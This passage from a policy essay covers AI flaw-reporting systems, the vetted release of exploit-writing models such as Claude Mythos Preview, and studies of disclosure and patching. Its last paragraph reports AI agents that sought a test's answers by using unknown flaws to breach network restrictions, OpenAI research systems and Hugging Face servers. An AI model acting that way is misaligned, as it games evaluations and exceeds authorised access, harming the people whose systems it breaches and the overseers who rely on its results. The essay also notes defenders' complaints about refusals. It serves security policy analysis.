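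Judging each release by its marginal risk can also make a harmful trend look harmless. Suppose an open model would let attackers do an extra $10 million of damage a month, and four developers plan to release equivalent models at three-month intervals. The first release brings the damage forward by three months, which adds $30 million. The other three add nothing. Yet if all four developers waited a year, attackers would do $120 million less damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up.

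Shevlane and Dafoe had anticipated this problem. They told researchers to disregard the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice if the field can agree on a rule. But if one capable developer will release its weights whatever the others do, the others can only delay public access to such models by withholding theirs.

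That developer may well be Chinese, and China's policy is not settled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observed that Xi Jinping called in a July speech both for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Other governments have little influence over what China decides. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that export controls can still help, but only if they apply at the right points, because a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them.

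### Reporting flaws in AI systems

People also find flaws in AI models, such as ways to make a model break its developer's rules. The older debate applies almost unchanged to these flaws, because there is a vendor who can release a fix. A company that runs its model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, which Microsoft could not do with Windows 98. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone stop using the old one.

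In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and concluded that AI was "decades behind" software. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports. Some people simply posted their discoveries on social media.

The three developers in the survey offered the following channels. HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that handle flaw reports for others.

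| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI programme | Vulnerabilities | 8 or 9 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | 6 to 9 | No | No |

Each company's reporting channel covers only its own products, but one flaw can affect many companies' models, just as the sendmail flaw affected many vendors' versions of Unix. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A finder who wants to warn everyone has to fill in a separate form for each company.

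Longpre and colleagues therefore built FLARE-AI, a single form that can send one report to many developers, security agencies and public databases. CERT, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it. The system does not store the reports, which reduces the risk that someone will steal a whole collection of unfixed flaws. But sending a report to more recipients makes a leak more likely, as Levy warned about closed groups. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

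In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed accepting reports of any kind of flaw, including behaviour that violates a developer's unstated policies. This would catch problems that a narrower definition would miss, such as biased answers. It would also make it harder to agree that a flaw exists or that the developer has fixed it, and a disclosure deadline depends on both. Longpre and colleagues left the length of any deadline for policymakers to consider. Of the existing reporting forms, only CERT's and Google's include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to.

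L0pht's demand for working proof can be impossible to meet in AI. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a tester who saves an example as evidence may be committing a crime. FLARE-AI screens out reports of such material at the start and directs the person reporting it to the proper authorities.

L0pht's members could examine their own copies of Windows, but someone who tests a closed AI model needs an account, which the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked developers to promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith and follow established disclosure practices, and not to close their accounts. It objected that Meta and Anthropic had reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, since a company embarrassed by a report could then withdraw its protection. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues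 still called such protection essential, and warned that better reporting forms would not settle whether a tester could be held liable.

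## Limited release of AI models that find and exploit flaws

Sometimes the attack tool in dispute is an AI model. In early 2026 Anthropic had to decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this, and Mosk attributes the ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. When given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit.

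Back Orifice gave every operator the same functions, so antivirus companies could learn to recognise it. Mythos Preview can write a new exploit for each target, but the same ability also helps vendors find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work on their own and open-source software, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the reason was that other developers would soon have similar models, perhaps without the same commitment to safety, and defenders needed to act before then.

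The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a carefully maintained operating system, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Ozment and Schechter had found that the supply of flaws in OpenBSD was slowly running out. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, a kind of fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known in April without helping attackers in the meantime.

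Government testers confirmed that the model was unusually capable. Mosk reports that it solved 73 per cent of the expert-level hacking exercises set by Britain's AISI; a year earlier, no model could solve any of them. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on an undefended company network in three of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, an exploit-writing test run by CAISI, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's best public model and 21.4 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

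On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and ENISA reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

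### How the companies vet users now

Anthropic's public models block most security work. In October 2026 it replaced Glasswing and a smaller programme with a single scheme that anyone with a paid account can apply to join (Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026)). Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, describes three levels of access:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
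|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized access together with the US government. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members to that level.

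OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, but the models themselves still refuse many requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a company test using requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with the usual filters and 2.0 per cent under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent under Red.

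In April OpenAI promised to use objective criteria and to admit legitimate users of all sizes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. But OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. This criterion requires judgement and probably favours applicants who are already well known.

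### Comparison with the closed lists

Neil Gorsuch screened applicants to the Zardoz mailing list in much the same way. The AI companies ask for more proof, but they still face the question of who should choose the members, which Levy put to closed groups in 2001. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

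Independent researchers had no access at first, although about 7,200 people and teams outside the Glasswing firms were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. They can now apply for Defense access as individuals, but not for the level that allows exploit development. Anthropic also bars companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models. This also affects the people in many countries who use Chinese phones and routers.

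Zardoz and Glasswing differ most in what a thief could take. When Phoenix and Electron got hold of the Zardoz archive, they could keep and copy it. A Glasswing partner sends requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers, so a thief who steals the partner's password can use the model only until somebody closes the account. Anthropic also limits this risk by requiring applicants to replace their access keys at least every seven days.

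The model's reports are easier to steal because they are ordinary text. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and had not disclosed most of them. A thief who took even part of this collection would learn about many more unfixed flaws than Zardoz ever described. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of members, as Levy had argued.

### What changed at the firms with access

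Mosk studied whether access to Mythos Preview improved security at 13 firms: the 12 launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which could not have joined. Many make similar products, and they had domestic AI models, though weaker ones.

The study covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. If N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published in a month, the model is

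log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect accounts for some firms always publishing more flaws than others, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect every firm. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, access was associated with about 120 per cent more published flaws, or 36 more per firm each month.

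Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the additional flaws were not mainly trivial. The median time between reserving a flaw's CVE number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which indicates that the firms were not clearing out old reports. After firms gained access, the number of published flaws found by the average firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32.

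Some of Mosk's checks support the result. Mosk found no effect when pretending that the launch had happened a year earlier, and leaving out any one firm made little difference. But a comparison with 26 large firms outside China gave an increase of only about 40 per cent, with weaker statistical support. That comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic admitted more organisations, and the increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in those first two months.

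Outside researchers changed where they looked for flaws. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month. Mosk concluded that they had moved to code where they did not have to compete with the model, though part of the decline may have begun earlier. Glasswing firms still received about three times as many outside reports as before, mostly from people with no credited flaws in 2024.

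The results on attacks require more careful interpretation. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70 per cent.

However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. Before the launch, the 13 firms together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7 per cent, within three months. If the firms published 850 a month and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall to 0.8 per cent even though no attacks had been prevented. Mosk recognises this and treats the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established".

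The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not cause a large increase in attacks. It could have detected a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall. It does not yet show that the firms removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Rescorla would have expected this if attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, but six months is too short to tell. By the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in the following six months.

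Attacks on Chinese products are also harder to compare, because observers usually notice them months later. Only eight flaws in Chinese products from the main period had known attacks within three months, compared with 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. Mosk could see when vendors released fixes, but not when users installed them.

### More flaws than people can fix

Mosk found no sign that the Glasswing firms had become slower at fixing flaws. But Mosk measured repair times only for flaws that vendors had already fixed or disclosed, so the data exclude flaws still waiting for a fix, of which there may be many. The partners found their 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. The first figure covers about 50 organisations and the second only 13 firms, but the gap is wide enough that Mosk thinks the main constraint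 may become fixing flaws rather than finding them.

The firms in the study were also large, while many open-source maintainers have few or no staff. In May, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that its partners had found many flaws but that risk had not yet fallen enough. It began offering free scans and proposed patches to open-source projects. In August it had set aside $35 million in credits for using its models to help such projects fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

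AI can write patches, but current models are often better at attacking. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave AI systems 209 known memory flaws and asked them both to exploit and to repair each one:

| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

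Because a model may have seen published fixes for known flaws during training, Heldt and colleagues also tested five software environments whose flaws had no public solutions. On average, repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of them and lower in three. The researchers chose software they knew well and scored attacks and repairs by different rules, so these results do not show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

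They found that another exploit still worked in 92 of the 524 cases (18 per cent) in which a defender had stopped the original one. Many of the cases came from the same sessions, so this is not a general failure rate. But a maintainer who accepts an AI-written patch because the first attack no longer works may leave users exposed.

Users also have far more patches to install. By June the Glasswing firms together were publishing more than four times as many flaws a month as they had on average in 2025, according to Mosk. Disclosures by other firms outside China rose too, most of all after Anthropic admitted more organisations in June. Mosk also cites Epoch AI, a research organisation, which found a similar jump in serious flaws at 21 large technology firms.

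By Mosk's figures, attackers had exploited about 1.6 per cent of the flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. If that share stayed the same while the number of published flaws doubled, attackers would exploit twice as many. But the number exploited in the 13 Glasswing firms' products stayed level.

Organisations that were already slow to patch have the most to lose. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations" and cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many such firms have escaped attack because there are more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them.

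Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that protection by making each attack cheaper. In an invented example, an attack on a small firm has a 1 per cent chance of earning $50,000, or $500 on average. A criminal whose time costs $2,000 per attack would lose money, but one who can run an AI agent for $100 would profit, so the firm becomes a target even though it has changed nothing.

### From a patch to an exploit

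Most of the people who opposed publishing exploit code wanted to give users time to install the patch. Withholding the code gives users that time only if attackers cannot quickly write the exploit themselves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that a GPT-4 agent built by Kang and colleagues exploited 87 per cent of a set of publicly disclosed flaws, an early sign that AI might let attackers write exploits quickly. Older models and ordinary vulnerability scanners exploited none. By February 2026 researchers had built several systems that generate exploits from a flaw's public CVE entry, according to *AXE* (2026).

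Results from 2026 depend on what counts as an exploit. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 96 per cent of Heldt and colleagues' 209 known flaws, but it was given crash reports and only had to reproduce observable evidence of the attack. Taking control of a machine is harder. In ExploitGym, a test built from 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 (17 per cent) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13 per cent).

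Withholding a finished exploit therefore still had some value for most of those flaws when researchers ran the tests. But newer models have already done better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed both GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's earlier security model on ExploitGym. Attackers also don't need an exploit for every flaw. If AI can write exploits for 17 per cent of 1,000 newly patched flaws, attackers could obtain 170 exploits without anyone publishing them.

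The protection depends on how much time it gives users. Cyentia found that organisations took about a month to fix half their vulnerable machines. If they patch at a steady rate, the share still vulnerable after t days is

S(t) = 2^(−t/30)

Skilled developers in Ablon and Bogart's data took a median of 22 days to write an exploit. About 60 per cent of machines would still be vulnerable by then, so withholding the exploit code used to protect about 40 per cent from a skilled attacker. If a model needs one day to write the exploit, 98 per cent of machines would still be vulnerable, and withholding the code would protect only 2 per cent.

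Nobody has yet measured how much sooner real attacks now follow a patch. Mosk could not estimate it because attackers had begun exploiting only five of the Glasswing firms' flaws in the 90 days after disclosure. Mosk found that public exploit code for those firms' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in proportion to disclosures, while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. Attackers seem to have had more exploits than they could use. If Murphy and Stone are right, AI agents will make it easier to use the remaining exploits.

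Withholding exploit code still helps against people who have no capable model or whose model refuses. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of OpenAI's advanced attack requests. But GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, scored 0.593 out of 1 for attacks in Heldt and colleagues' nonpublic environments, close to Claude Opus 5's 0.600. Someone who can run GLM-5.3 may need only a detailed advisory to produce a working exploit.

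### Wide release, vetted release or no release

The case for wide release is that most defenders don't have access to limited releases. Many defenders have complained that leading models refuse legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Attackers can use open-weight models instead.

Murphy and Stone describe an argument by Garfinkel and Dafoe that also supports wide release in the long run. When attackers and defenders both invest little in looking for flaws, further investment mostly helps the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both invest a lot, it helps the defender, who can eventually find nearly all the flaws in a system that does not change. Wide release could therefore help a large software company that scans all its code but harm a small firm that leaves old software running. Murphy and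 Stone stress that many organisations will not make the investment on which the argument depends.

Vetted release gives the people who write the most important software a head start. Glasswing's head start lasted about five and a half months, from the launch in April until late September, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. Anthropic considers that model comparable to Mythos Preview. The Glasswing firms used the time to disclose many more flaws, and there was no large rise in attacks on their products. This is reasonable evidence that vetting can work for a while.

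Once attackers have a comparable model, strict vetting mainly slows defenders who follow the rules. This gives the companies good reason to admit more people, and both have done so. OpenAI argues for giving such models to trusted defenders everywhere before attackers use AI on a large scale. Vetting still has some value once attackers have a comparable model, because it stops the strongest new models from going straight to criminals. But as equivalent open models appear, vetting has to become quicker and easier to pass. Anthropic was already missing its two-week target for Red Team applications.

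A developer can also withhold a model. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed its model Astra after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, though a later version is now public. A delay gives the developer time to build better safeguards and might give maintainers time to work on known flaws. But undiscovered flaws remain for the next developer's model to find, so a delay protects users only if other developers wait too.

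A model can do harm even when customers have no access to it. Heldt and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, running with reduced safeguards, were looking for the answers to a test. The agents used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions, then broke into OpenAI's research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.
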